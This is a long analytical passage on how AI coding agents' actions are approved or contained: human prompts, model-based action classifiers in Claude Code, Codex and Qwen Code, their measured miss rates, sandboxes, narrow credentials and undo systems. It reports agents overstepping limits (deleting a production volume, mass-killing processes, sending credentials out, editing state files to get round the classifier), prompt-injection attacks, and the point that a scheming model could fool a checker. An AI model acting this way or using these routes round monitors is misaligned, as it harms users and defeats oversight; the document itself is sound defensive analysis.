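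To reduce prompts, Yan had a third group of 35 people set rules in advance, when they were fresh. They chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private data. They saw 10.9 prompts on average instead of 18, but they blocked only about 40 per cent of the actions that went beyond the task, a smaller share than either of the other groups.

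The main reason was that they had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, and then approved 67 per cent of the unrequested actions they were asked about. People who had to approve every action approved only 40 per cent of the same actions. Setting rules may have made people feel protected, but that can't be determined from the study. Some may also have liked what the agent offered. For example, most people in every group approved an unrequested call to the airport to confirm a flight. The rules worked when people made a firm choice, and "never" stopped all 31 of the unrequested actions it covered.

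Approving a plan replaces many small decisions with one larger one. Users rejected 39 per cent of plans, which suggests that they take this decision seriously. Plan approval also suits what people are good at noticing, because a plan shows the agent's direction before it starts work. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 65 per cent of developers said that they step in when an agent has misunderstood the task or is heading in the wrong direction, but only 34 per cent said that they do so when it is about to run a risky or destructive command.

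However, a plan protects the user only if the agent follows it. At PocketOS, no plan written beforehand would have included deleting a volume. The host would have to compare each call with the plan and ask again when the agent departs from it.

The host can also schedule checks at points within a long task. In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025) calculated where to place these checks to minimise the expected time spent checking, finding mistakes and redoing work. In a test with 48 people, this reduced completion time by 13.5 per cent compared with checking only at the end, and 81 per cent of them preferred it. The model minimises time rather than harm, so it would need another term to account for losses that redoing the work cannot repair.

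Prompts can also state the consequence of an action, not just the action. In an example from Hossain and colleagues, a user tells an agent to send an auditor "summary totals only". The agent later asks to send the auditor `report.csv`. The recipient is right and the file name looks ordinary, but the file contains the raw invoices. The researchers' prompt repeats the user's instruction and adds that "the attachment was built from raw invoice rows".

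One study compared four types of prompt with 80 volunteers, 20 for each type. Every volunteer made 12 decisions, half of them about requests that broke the user's instructions.

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact arguments | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
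| The arguments, the user's instructions and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, organised around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. The last two prompts contained the same facts and differed only in how the facts were organised. After adjustment, the prompt that stated the consequence did 7.9 percentage points better, but the 95 per cent interval ran from 3.8 points worse to 19.7 points better, so the true difference could be zero. Stating the consequence also made no difference for violations that depended on a chain of earlier steps, where volunteers approved 7 of 30 requests with each prompt.

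The fuller prompt takes about twice as long to answer as the short description, 16.9 seconds more, but raises *q* from 45.0 to 75.8 per cent. Under the *p* × *q* × *L* rule, the extra time is justified when *p* × *L* is worth more than about 55 seconds of the person's time (16.9 ÷ 0.308), ignoring wrong refusals. A payment to a new supplier would meet that condition, but renaming a file would not. In real use *q* would probably be lower for both prompts, because far fewer than half of the requests would be unsafe.

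## Letting a model judge each action instead of a person

People lose attention after fifty questions, so several coding agents can instead hand the decision to an action classifier, a model that allows or blocks tool calls. The best documented classifier is in Claude Code's auto mode. Anthropic has published the classifier's design, default rules and some of its error rates, and independent researchers have tested it since April 2026.

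### How auto mode handles a tool call

According to Anthropic's current documentation, Claude Code takes each call through a fixed order and stops at the first step that settles it:

1. If the user has written a rule for the call, Claude Code follows the rule, with exceptions for some especially risky cases.
2. If the call only reads something, or edits a file inside the project folder, it normally runs.
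3. Almost everything else goes to the classifier, including shell commands, web requests and most calls to other suppliers' tools.
4. If the classifier blocks the call, the agent receives a reason and can try something safer. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, auto mode pauses and Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

If the classifier returns no verdict, Claude Code denies the call, so the check is fail-closed.

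A read-only list is therefore still the first filter, even in a system built to replace prompts. Anthropic wrote this list for Claude Code's own tools, so unlike `readOnlyHint`, it does not depend on the honesty of a server's author. But it has the same weakness, because an agent like the one at PocketOS could still read a file with a token in it at step 2. The `curl` request that used the token would go to the classifier, whose default rules now cover deleting a database or similar resource that the agent did not create and the user did not name.

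Anthropic exempts edits inside the project from the classifier because the user can review them later in version control. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Code 128 operations tasks, such as cancelling jobs and cleaning up old files. They found that 36.8 per cent of the actions that changed something were edits inside the project, so the classifier did not check them. When the usual command for a clean-up was unavailable, the agent often edited the files that recorded the system's state, which had the same effect but bypassed the classifier.

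### What the classifier receives

The classifier receives the user's messages, the project's standing instructions and the agent's tool calls, except for simple lookups. Claude Code removes the agent's explanations because they could mislead the classifier, for instance if the agent wrote that the user had "implicitly approved" an action earlier. It also removes everything the tools returned, because attackers can plant instructions there.

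Anthropic also tested the classifier with other combinations of inputs. Adding the explanations and tool results made it worse at catching overeager actions. With tool calls alone, it missed the fewest overeager actions but blocked things that users had plainly asked for.

Without tool results, the classifier can't tell whether an agent that cancels a job by number took the number from a list of the user's jobs or made it up.

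The check has two stages. In the first, the model answers only yes or no and is instructed to err on the side of blocking. Most calls pass and run immediately. If the first stage flags a call, the model reads the same input again and reasons about it before deciding. The slow, expensive reasoning therefore runs only on the few calls that might need it.

Two other checks run alongside. One scans tool results for planted instructions and adds a warning before the agent reads them. In the other, the classifier checks any assignment the agent delegates to a second agent before that agent starts. The second agent treats its assignment as the user's request, so everything it does might look authorised.

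The classifier has far more information than a label on a tool provides. It can consider the arguments, some information about the destination, and what the user said, but it can get any of these wrong.

### What the March 2026 error rates mean for a day's work

Anthropic tested the classifier on 10,000 ordinary tool calls by its employees, 52 real overeager actions and 1,000 artificial attempts to send data out.

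| | Ordinary calls wrongly blocked | Overeager actions missed | Attempts to send data out missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes about 95 per cent of the false alarms, but more than doubles the misses.

Suppose that a developer's agents make 500 tool calls a day and that one call in 1,000 is dangerous (both numbers are invented). With no check, a dangerous action would go through every other day. The two stages together would let one through about every 12 working days and wrongly block two safe calls a day. A wrong block usually leads only to a retry, because the agent looks for another way to continue. In a company with 100 such developers, eight or nine dangerous actions would still get through every day.

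On these assumptions, about five in six blocks would be mistakes, because dangerous calls are so rare. A count of blocks is therefore poor evidence that a classifier is working. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), an article on Anthropic's product blog, reports that about 10 per cent of one team's sessions at the software company Gusto included a block, and treats this as evidence that the classifier is "doing real work". But if the classifier wrongly blocks 0.4 per cent of calls, a session of 26 harmless calls has a one-in-ten chance of at least one block, so all the blocks at Gusto could have been false alarms.

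The 17 per cent figure is much less certain than the 0.4 per cent. It corresponds to about nine misses in 52 cases, which gives a 95 per cent confidence interval of 9 to 30 per cent. For the developer above, that means between one miss every 21 working days and one every seven. The interval accounts only for sampling error. Anthropic took the 52 cases from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it later, so they don't include overeager actions that nobody noticed. Those may well be harder for a classifier to catch too.

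In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier wrongly inferred that the user had consented. For example, it might treat the user's approval of a similar action earlier in the session as covering the new one. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions, but the drawbacks of each change outweighed its benefits.

This mistake is understandable, because a force-push is visible in the command, while consent depends on how much the user meant a sentence to cover. Under the current rules, writing "you can force-push" does not clear the block, because the message must also name what makes the action dangerous, such as the branch. An approval normally covers one action. The classifier should also block a push after the user has written "don't push", but Claude Code shortens long conversations to fit the model's memory, and that message can disappear. Anthropic recommends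 a deny rule when a restriction must be guaranteed.

### Comparing flagged sessions

When Anthropic made auto mode the default in August 2026, it published the experiment in which 1,053 testers caught far fewer dangerous commands than the classifier, along with evidence from real use. The evidence from real use came from May and June sessions that Anthropic's safety pipeline had flagged for review, all from accounts that had agreed to share their data. A model graded each session for the severity of any harm and for how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Serious harm, meaning at least 7 on a ten-point scale, occurred without the user's explicit request in 6.3 per cent of manually approved sessions and 2.4 per cent of auto-mode sessions. Auto mode also had the lower rate at every other severity level that Anthropic tested.

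These are shares of flagged sessions, so they depend on how readily the pipeline flags sessions in each mode. Suppose each mode has 10,000 sessions, ten of which contain serious unrequested harm. If the pipeline flags 159 manual sessions and 417 auto-mode ones, including all the harmful ones, the shares are 6.3 and 2.4 per cent, even though the two modes are equally safe. Something like this could happen if the pipeline also flags dangerous attempts that the classifier then blocks. Anthropic's post does not report how many sessions the pipeline flagged in each mode.

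Users also don't choose their mode at random. Chad Kunsman, an engineer at Gusto, told Vorwerck about switching out of auto mode to work on production infrastructure, as Anthropic advises, and checking each call by hand. If many people do this, manual sessions offer more opportunities for serious harm. Auto-mode sessions may run longer and contain more actions, which could bias the comparison in the other direction.

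To find out which mode is safer, Anthropic would have to assign modes at random and count the harm in all sessions. The existing comparison supports the narrower conclusion that serious unrequested harm happens in real use even when people approve the actions. It fits the evidence that people often approve prompts without judging them well, but it doesn't measure how much harm auto mode prevents.

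### Attacks from outside, and actions blocked inside

Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, spent two weeks inserting artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions. It shared some of the successful attacks with Anthropic, which then gave the classifier more information, such as whether a repository is public. Apollo tested the new version on further attacks that Anthropic had not seen. It caught about half of those the old version had missed, and missed about 2 per cent of those the old version had caught. Across all the attacks, including those Anthropic had seen while making its changes, the miss rate fell from 12 to 7 per cent. The result on the unseen attacks is therefore better evidence that the improvement extends to new ones. Apollo designed the attacks to find weaknesses, so neither miss rate applies to ordinary work.

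Anthropic also describes three actions that the classifier blocked inside the company. Two were the attempts to publish an internal report and to assign an administrator role. In the third, Claude tried to kill processes across about two thousand pods (groups of running programs on a cluster) and queued deletions that would have shut down hundreds of processors during training jobs. These cases show that the classifier can stop serious mistakes, but they don't show how many it misses.

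Anthropic also commissioned Trajectory Labs to test 72 prompt-injection scenarios, ten times each. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode. However, only 0.09 per cent on average succeeded against the latest Claude models with permission checks off, so the classifier had almost nothing to stop. The results for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex are more informative about action classifiers in general. The attacks succeeded 19.03 per cent of the time with full access and 5.83 per cent with a reviewing model.

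Willison responded that he would like more independent confirmation of the result for Claude. Crosley's *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary* describes a later attack that was not in the test set and succeeded in 60 to 80 per cent of a handful of trial runs. A score of zero on a fixed set of attacks gives little assurance about attacks outside that set.

### Codex and Qwen Code

OpenAI's counterpart, Auto-review, has a second agent review only requests that would take Codex outside its sandbox, for example to reach the network or change files elsewhere. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, these include MCP tool calls that need approval because of their annotations. MCP's labels therefore still affect which calls the second agent reviews, even when no person sees a prompt.

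The reviewer in Codex receives more than Claude Code's classifier does, including tool results and the agent's visible messages, though not its hidden reasoning. It can also run its own read-only checks. This access helps the reviewer identify what a command will affect, but also exposes it to planted text and the agent's arguments. After three denials in a row, or ten within the last 50 reviews, Codex stops the agent's current turn.

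In Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, OpenAI illustrates its internal use with a sample of 10,000 actions:

| What happened | Actions |
|---|---|
| Ran inside the sandbox, without review | 9,280 |
| Reviewed and approved | 713 |
| Denied, and the agent found a safer way | 4 |
| Denied, and the agent stopped to ask the user | 3 |

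Manual approval would have interrupted people 720 times instead of three. OpenAI also reports that the reviewer approved 99.1 per cent of a sample of requests that users had approved. This shows that it rarely blocks actions users would approve, but if those users were approving out of habit, agreeing with them doesn't show good judgement.

The reviewer caught 90.3 per cent of the cases of overeager behaviour that OpenAI invented. This figure can't be compared with Anthropic's 17 per cent miss rate to rank the two products, because Anthropic used real cases. The reviewer also caught 99.3 per cent of prompt injections that tried to run an attacker's code or send data out, but 90.2 per cent once OpenAI included destructive deletions and tampering with data. Trębacz and colleagues say that most of the additional misses were not serious. They also warn that their testers could mislead the reviewer,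 and that it offers no guarantee.

Qwen Code, a coding agent from Alibaba's Qwen team, is closer to Claude Code. Its *Approval Mode* page describes a language model that evaluates shell commands and network calls. Deny rules, ask rules and specific allow rules take precedence over the model's judgement, and the *Auto Mode* page says the program suspends allow rules broad enough to let any code run. The classifier also has two stages and does not receive tool results. Neither page gives error rates, so the evidence on how well it works comes from other sources.

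### Independent tests

The first independent test of auto mode, by Ji and colleagues, gave much less favourable results than Anthropic's own. It used tasks in which the user's goal was clear but its limits were not. Auto mode let through 81.0 per cent of the unauthorised actions. Of the 160 actions that reached the classifier, it still let through 70.3 per cent of the unauthorised ones and blocked 31.9 per cent of the authorised ones.

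In November 2026, Yang, Zhou and colleagues tested newer versions of all three products on the same tasks in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*. An action counted as out of scope if it affected anything the benchmark's answer key did not permit. The researchers then gave each request an extra sentence stating the limits, and had the checkers judge the same actions again.

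| Product | Out-of-scope actions approved | Authorised actions blocked | Out-of-scope actions approved with limits stated | Authorised actions blocked with limits stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 54% (13 of 24) | 37% | 8% | 2% |
| Codex | 93% (78 of 84) | 10% | 20–26% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% (28 of 35) | 31% | 20% | 2% |

With the original requests, none of the checkers blocked out-of-scope actions significantly more often than authorised ones. The samples are small, and verdicts vary between runs. When the researchers resubmitted Claude Code's 24 out-of-scope actions twice under the original requests, the checker approved 10 the first time and 16 the second.

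The miss rates are high because most of the out-of-scope actions, 132 of 143, broke a rule that appeared in neither the request nor the tool results. In one task, the user asks the agent to delete old experiment files for a range of tickets, but the answer key allows only the user's own files to be deleted, a limit that isn't in the request. A careful person who didn't know the user could have approved many of these actions too. The test therefore measures how much users leave unsaid as well as how well the checkers judge.

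A stronger model cannot supply a missing rule, and replacing the checkers' models with stronger ones did not help Codex or Qwen Code. For Claude Code, misses fell from 10 to 1, but only because the stronger model refused every one of the 197 second-stage requests and Claude Code treats a refusal as a block. Wrong blocks on another set of 224 authorised actions rose from 23 to 134.

Stating the limits helped the agents even more than it helped the checkers. When Yang and colleagues reran the tasks with the added sentence, the three agents proposed no out-of-scope actions in 384 runs. The researchers had derived these sentences from the answer key, so the stated limits were complete and correct. Users would have to think of the right limits themselves, so the benefit would probably be smaller.

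Some mistakes remained even with clear limits. In one run, Codex's reviewer rated 30 out-of-scope actions as poorly authorised and medium risk but still approved 16 of them, usually because the damage would be small or reversible. This is consistent with OpenAI's *running codex safely*, which says the reviewer can approve low-risk actions, or high-risk ones that the user has sufficiently authorised. Such a policy gives authorisation less weight when the expected damage is small, although someone else's files are off limits even if a backup exists.

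Commands whose text doesn't show what they do, such as `python cleanup.py`, can also get past a classifier. In October 2026, *Shall We Approve?* tested auto mode on 682 tasks in which an agent could easily do harm, and on 102 tasks in which the user asked the agent to run a script or program with hidden harmful effects.

| Approval system | Tasks that ended in harm | Hidden-harm tasks that ended in harm |
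|---|---|---|
| No approval | 19.7% | 71.6% |
| Claude Code's auto mode | 14.8% | 62.7% |
| Auto mode's classifier replaced by a model that receives the observed effects | 10.0% | 6.9% |

In the third row, the approving model received a report of what each command had done in a trial run. The large improvement suggests that the model needed information more than strictness. When it had the conversation but no report, it blocked 61.8 per cent of harmless tasks with identical commands, compared with 2.0 per cent for the version in the table. For the auto mode figures, the researchers tested Claude Code's procedure with an OpenAI model as the classifier and a Chinese model, GLM-5.3-Flash, as the agent, not with the models that Anthropic uses.

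All these tests count what an agent happened to do. Sharma, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Ajar*, measured which actions a checker would allow if the agent tried them. For each of 97 harmless tasks, such as updating a rent payment, they generated tool calls that the task did not need, such as redirecting a different payment to a stranger. They weighted these calls from 1, for a reversible read, to 27, for an irreversible action involving other people or money.

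By weight, auto mode allowed 30 per cent of the unneeded calls, while four research systems using the same deciding model allowed 8 to 11 per cent. But auto mode interfered much less with legitimate work than most of them did. It refused at most 2.5 per cent of the legitimate calls, compared with 5 to 32 per cent for the others, and reduced the share of completed tasks by only 3.4 percentage points. A stricter system need not complete fewer tasks, however. Progent, which writes a policy for each task and updates it as results come in, allowed 10 per cent of the unneeded calls without reducing the share of completed tasks. The comparison is slightly uneven, because Sharma and colleagues had to instruct Claude to propose the calls and could not score those it declined to make.

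### Shared mistakes, vendors' tests and responsibility

One objection to action classifiers is that the agent and its checker may make the same mistakes. If both models misread the request in the same way, the check adds little. In Yang and colleagues' test, Qwen Code used the same model for both, while Claude Code used two Claude models. The vendors reply that the checker has a separate job and different input. The agent is trying to finish the task and may treat a refusal as an obstacle, while the checker only has to decide whether one action should run.

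Using a checker from another company may not be enough. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) tested ten models from several companies on reviewing one another's code. Lenient reviewers accepted 77 to 95 per cent of the wrong programs, and strict ones rejected 41 to 58 per cent of the correct ones. Given a wrong and a correct version by the same author, reviewers judged both correctly in at most 19 per cent of pairs. This is indirect evidence, because reviewing code is a different task from approving actions. But it fits the finding about unstated limits, since two models that lack the same fact can make the same mistake even if different companies built them.

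The best argument for keeping a person involved is that the user may know that fact. Anthropic's testers lacked this advantage because they were not working on their own projects. When the limits are unclear, having the checker ask the user one specific question, such as whether the clean-up includes colleagues' files, would be better than a routine prompt. Yang and colleagues also suggest this, but did not measure how often such questions would be needed.

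The two models could also share a hidden goal, or the agent could deceive the checker. Anthropic says its classifier can block a harmful action whatever reasoning led to it. But OpenAI says Auto-review does not protect against a scheming model, which could make a harmful request look harmless or act inside the sandbox, where actions are not reviewed.

Another objection is that the most favourable numbers come from the companies that sell the products. Anthropic and OpenAI designed most of the tests themselves, and Anthropic chose the outside firms whose results it published. The independent results are worse and show that the miss rate can exceed 17 per cent, but they come from tasks with missing limits or hidden harm, so they don't show that the vendors' numbers are wrong. A user's own miss rate will depend heavily on how precisely they write requests and how much of the agent's work runs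 through scripts.

Finally, no person approves each action, as someone would at a permission prompt. Responsibility for a bad deletion therefore falls on whoever chose the mode, wrote the rules and gave the agent its access. Kunsman accepts this, telling Vorwerck that "you're still responsible for what happens." That is fair for an engineer who picks the mode for each task, but harder to defend when applied to someone who starts Claude Code with its default settings and has seen only a notice about auto mode.

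A person who approves hundreds of commands without reading them provides little accountability, so not much is lost when a model approves them instead. Losing careful review is a real loss, and Anthropic wrote in March that auto mode is "arguably a regression" for people who review carefully. Users can keep the decisions that matter most to them. For example, Evan Magnussen, who manages platform engineering at the healthcare company Garner Health, uses auto mode in every session but has configured it not to approve emails or Slack messages to other people.

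## Limiting what the agent can reach, and making actions undoable

People and classifiers both let some harmful calls through. The damage from such a call depends on what the agent can reach and whether anyone can reverse the action, and developers can influence both in advance.

A label only describes a tool, so a `delete_file` tool labelled read-only can still delete files. If the operating system gives the server's program no write access, the deletion fails regardless of the label or what the model has read. Model Context Protocol's blog notes that developers of autonomous agents tend to see confirmation prompts as friction and rely on controls like this, while large companies want more labels.

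### Sandboxes

A sandbox restricts which files a program can open or change and which network addresses it can contact. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* describes the one in Claude Code. The operating system lets commands change files only in the working folder. Network traffic has to pass through a proxy, a program outside the sandbox that forwards requests only to approved addresses. Both limits also apply to any program a command starts, so `python cleanup.py` can't delete a file outside the folder, whatever the script contains.

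The two limits depend on each other. Without the network limit, an agent under an attacker's influence could read login keys and send them out, and without the file limit, it could change system files to escape the sandbox and regain network access. Commands inside the sandbox can run without a person's approval, so Anthropic's own staff saw 84 per cent fewer permission prompts.

A sandbox also works when the user has been fooled. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes a security exercise in which a researcher tricked an employee into pasting a prompt that looked like routine work but included an instruction to send cloud credentials to an outside address. Claude did so in 24 of 25 runs. A classifier that checks whether the user asked for an action is unlikely to flag this one, because the instruction was in the user's own prompt, but a network limit still blocks the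 transfer.

The list of approved addresses needs regular attention, because approving an address allows everything that someone can do there, including uploads to other people's accounts. Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, has to contact Anthropic's servers to function. An outside researcher showed that a planted file could make Claude upload the user's files to an attacker's account at that approved address. Anthropic now has the proxy reject requests that don't carry the session's own token.

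The sandbox also needs maintenance. On Linux, Claude Code's sandbox depends on extra packages, according to Anthropic's documentation. Claude Almanac, an unofficial guide, describes a setting that makes Claude Code fail if the sandbox is missing. This implies that Claude Code will otherwise run without a sandbox unless an administrator changes the setting.

Sandboxing the agent's commands does not restrict tools that run elsewhere. When Cowork runs on a user's computer, it executes code in a virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own operating system. Anthropic moved local MCP servers out of the virtual machine, partly because some need to reach databases on the user's computer. Remote servers run on their suppliers' machines. The sandbox therefore offers the least protection against third-party tools, the tools that most need labels. A user can sandbox a local server separately,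 but not a remote one.

Cowork also lets users give the agent read-only access to a folder, read-write access, or read-write access without deletion. These options resemble `readOnlyHint` and `destructiveHint`, but the restriction applies to the folder no matter what code the agent runs.

A sandbox helps little when the task requires an effect outside it. An agent without network access can't send an email, but once the user approves the mail service's address, the sandbox can't distinguish the right email from the wrong one. The strict sandbox in the Flowsh experiments stopped every attack, but the agent completed fewer than half of its tasks.

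### Narrow and short-lived credentials

A service can refuse a request that the agent's credentials do not permit, even if the agent has got past every other control. PocketOS lost its database because the agent found a token with far more access than the token's purpose required. Abdelwahab lists Railway's options as tokens for a whole account, one workspace or one project, and permissions that a user grants to a particular application. A project token can also be limited to one environment, and a token limited to staging could not have deleted a production volume.

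These account, workspace and project tokens differ in how much they cover, but Abdelwahab does not describe any of them as able to manage a web domain without also being able to delete a volume. This may explain why Crane complained that Railway's tokens couldn't be limited to particular tasks. Similarly, GitHub's documentation for its MCP server lists the same `repo` permission for reading an issue, editing one and merging a pull request, so an agent given this permission to read can also write.

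GitHub also offers fine-grained tokens, but they can break software that needs broader access. Classmethod's *Use GitHub MCP in Read-only mode* (2026) reports that GitHub's command-line program fails to display some pull requests with such a token, because the program also requests test results that the token doesn't cover. Errors like this give users a reason to go back to a broad token.

A short lifetime limits the damage from a forgotten credential. Railway's MCP server uses short-lived tokens and leaves none on the user's disk, so an agent searching old files would not find one. Claude Code on the web keeps the real GitHub credential outside the sandbox and gives the agent a substitute that works only with a proxy. When the agent pushes code, the proxy checks that the push goes to the configured branch, then adds the real credential and forwards the request.

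Someone still has to choose the permissions for each task, renew them and revoke old ones. And if the task is to email customers, even the narrowest credential that allows this also lets the agent quote the wrong price.

### Removing the write tools

The read-only mode of GitHub's MCP server removes every tool that can make changes. Classmethod tested this by starting the server in read-only mode and calling `create_repository`, which was no longer in the list of tools. The server replied that the tool was unknown.

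The server's code checks each tool's `readOnlyHint` to decide which tools to remove. It also removes any tool without the label, so the filter is fail-closed. Here the annotation does help enforce the restriction, because GitHub wrote the labels, the tools and the filter, and the server applies the filter before any host is involved. The user has to trust GitHub's code, but doesn't have to rely on the host to read the label.

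A wrong label or a bug in the filter would still let a write tool through. Classmethod therefore recommends testing the version in use and pairing the mode with a fine-grained token, so that GitHub refuses the write even if the filter fails. The mode restricts only this server, so it would not stop an agent that has a shell and a broad token.

GitHub (2025) added a setting that lets users narrow the list further by loading only the tools they name. It works together with read-only mode and needs little upkeep until the task changes. An agent that can read a pull request but not comment on it is useful for preparing a review, but a person has to post the review.

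### Four ways to undo an action

Agents that are supposed to change things need some write access, which developers can make safer by making the changes reversible. Patil, Zhang and colleagues set out this idea in *GoEX* (2024), two years before the systems described below. They argue that people often find it easier to judge an action's result than the code beforehand, so their software runs the action and then lets the user keep or undo the result. For actions that can't be undone, it tries to limit the possible damage by restricting the agent's access.

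There are four common techniques:

- **Snapshots.** The host saves the state of files or a database before the agent starts and can return to it later.
- **Staging and dry runs.** With staging, the agent's changes stay in a separate area until someone accepts them. A dry run only reports what a command would do.
- **Delayed deletion.** The service hides the data at once but erases it only after a waiting period.
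- **Compensating actions.** A second action offsets the first, such as a refund after a payment.

A snapshot can restore only what it includes. *Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) compared ways to recover after scripted agent failures and checked whether work could continue. Git's `restore` and `reset` commands failed this check in all 15 trials because they left behind files that Git was not tracking. Resetting and then deleting untracked files passed in 12 trials. The remaining failures came from changed file permissions, which Git's ordinary records don't fully cover. Deleting untracked files can also remove new work that the user never saved in Git.

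Delayed deletion is much simpler for the user. Abdelwahab explains that Railway extended its 48-hour delay to the API and also had to delay the deletion of backups, because the agent's request had made PocketOS's backups appear to be gone. The delay helps only if someone notices the deletion in time, and it doesn't prevent disruption in the meantime, such as customers arriving for cars while the booking records are missing.

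Compensating actions are the riskiest of the four because each one makes a further change. Patil and colleagues let a model write the undo for an action and test the pair on a small copy of the database or folder. They warn that pairing "send a Slack message" with "delete a Slack message" is not enough, because the delete operation might take the number of messages to delete as an input. The undo could then delete more than the original action added. Where a database supports it, they also offer the option of leaving the original change uncommitted until the user accepts it, which gives a firmer guarantee but can make other users wait.

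### When every call works and the result is still wrong

Trofimov and Novikov give the example of an agent that books a trip with a budget of 1,500 euros. To save time, it books a flight for 900 euros and a hotel for 700 at the same moment. Both calls succeed, but the total of 1,600 euros is over budget. The agent abandons the trip and cancels the hotel, but the flight is non-refundable, so the user loses 900 euros.

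No single call went wrong, and accurate labels on both booking tools would not have revealed the problem. The agent needed a way to get binding prices before buying, or a temporary hold on the flight that expired by itself.

Trofimov and Novikov describe eight kinds of failure like this, which they derive from what a host can know and do about an action's outcome:

| What goes wrong | Example | What the tools or a coordinator must provide |
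|---|---|---|
| An action happens twice | A payment succeeds but its confirmation is lost, so the agent pays again | A request number that makes repeats recognisable |
| A required action never happens | The agent assumes that an unconfirmed payment succeeded and completes the order | A reliable way to look up the outcome |
| The agent undoes something that never happened | It requests a refund for a payment that failed | A check of the outcome before the refund |
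| Something remains after cancellation | The non-refundable flight | A hold before purchase, or a cancellation that works |
| An action happens too early | A job offer goes out before the manager rejects the candidate | A preview, or a way to delay the offer |
| A later action relies on one that the agent withdraws | Invitations name a meeting room whose booking the agent then cancels | A record of what depends on what |
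| Two agents interfere with each other | Both publish incompatible changes to the same document | A shared rule for ordering changes |
| An outsider has already reacted | A supplier acts on an offer before the agent withdraws it | Control over who sees the offer before it is final |

MCP's annotations express none of these capabilities in full. `idempotentHint` comes closest: it can indicate that repeating a payment request is safe, but it doesn't provide the request number that would make repeating it safe. No annotation gives a way to look up an outcome, place a hold or cancel an action. The November 2025 specification added experimental "tasks", which let a host check later whether a long job has finished, but cancelling a task does not undo its effects.

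A server can offer these functions through ordinary tools and arguments, but a host must then handle each server's way of doing it. Trofimov and Novikov want MCP to standardise such promises, although a host would have to trust the promises just as it has to trust a read-only label.

The catalogue's eight kinds of failure don't cover every mistake. For example, an agent could make a booking for the wrong city without repeating it, finishing late or exceeding its budget. The catalogue also doesn't show how often each failure happens, so it is more useful as a checklist for designers than as an estimate of risk.

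### Transactions for agents: Atomix and Cordon

Databases handle some of these failures with transactions, which group changes so that either all of them take effect or none do. Two research systems from 2026 apply this idea to agents' tool calls. Both delay outside effects that they can't undo.

Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues (2026), in *Atomix*, have developers classify each tool by what the system can do about its effects. For a holiday booking, Atomix would proceed as follows:

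1. The agent reserves a flight, a hotel and a car. Atomix lets these calls run at once because it has a cancellation for each of them.
2. The agent requests a confirmation email. Atomix holds the email and tells the agent that it is queued.
3. When the agent has finished, Atomix closes the group to new actions. It waits until earlier work on the same reservations is complete, and can run a check that the developer has written.
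4. If everything is in order, Atomix sends the email. If something has failed, it discards the email and cancels the reservations in reverse order.

A non-refundable flight would have to go in the same class as the email. Atomix would then hold the purchase. If the agent had already looked up the prices, the developer's check could compare the total with the budget before any money was spent.

The researchers tested recovery on 30 simulated customer-service tasks, with a 30 per cent chance of a fault in each tool call. With Atomix, 57 per cent of tasks ended correctly and without leftover effects. Six alternatives achieved 0 to 7 per cent, but returning to a saved checkpoint and trying again achieved 53 per cent, one task fewer than Atomix. These results therefore do not show that Atomix is better than that simpler method.

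The advantage over checkpoints is clearer for emails. The researchers created 500 situations in which the email should not go out, for example because an earlier step had failed:

| Method | Emails wrongly sent, out of 500 |
|---|---|
| No protection | 500 |
| Compensating actions | 400 |
| Checkpoint and retry | 200 |
| Atomix | 0 |
| Atomix, with the email tool in the wrong class | 300 |

All the methods sent the 500 emails that should have gone out. Two other designs that hold emails also sent no unwanted ones, but they needed more code for each tool. The last row is a serious weakness for anyone hoping to avoid labels altogether, because Atomix enforces its rules only after someone has correctly classified the tool, and a misclassification lets most of the unwanted emails through. However, the person who connects the tool to Atomix classifies it, so the classification doesn't have to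 come from an unknown server.

For local files, Cordon relies less on fixed classes because it observes what commands change. It runs the commands on a separate copy of the files, puts outgoing messages in an outbox, and records which results each change or message came from. At the end, it checks the files, the outbox and this history together, then applies the changes, discards them or asks for approval.

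This lets Cordon detect a clean-up command that stays inside the permitted folder but deletes unusually many files. A sandbox would allow all those deletions, but Cordon can count them before the real files are deleted, even if the command is only `python cleanup.py`.

Chen and colleagues built 45 risky workflows and tested nine kinds of existing defence on five workflows each, using versions of the defences they wrote themselves. These stopped 14 of the 45 before any harm, detected five afterwards and missed 26. Cordon stopped all 45, but the researchers had designed the workflows around the kinds of risk that Cordon checks for, which makes the perfect score less surprising. None of the 45 was harmless, so the test didn't measure how often Cordon would stop legitimate work. On parts of two ordinary benchmarks, agents with Cordon completed about as many tasks as agents without it.

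Cordon discarded changes in a median of 4.17 milliseconds, and work could continue in all 15 recovery trials. The main delay came from approval. With one approval per risky workflow, the average task took 31.4 seconds instead of 25.6. Copying files also takes longer in large projects. Like Atomix, Cordon can hold only actions that pass through it. If a plugin contacts a service directly, the change may be final before Cordon has any record of it.

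### What still needs permission first

Sending an email cannot be undone once someone has read it. If the email revealed a confidential price, a correction may help, but the recipient still knows the price and may already have acted on it. Holding the email in an outbox allows time to stop it, but a person or a system still has to decide whether to send it.

Holding is also impossible when the agent needs the other party's response to continue. Trofimov and Novikov give the example of a negotiation, where the agent has to make a real offer to learn how the other side will react. A dry run could show the wording of the offer but not how the other side would respond.

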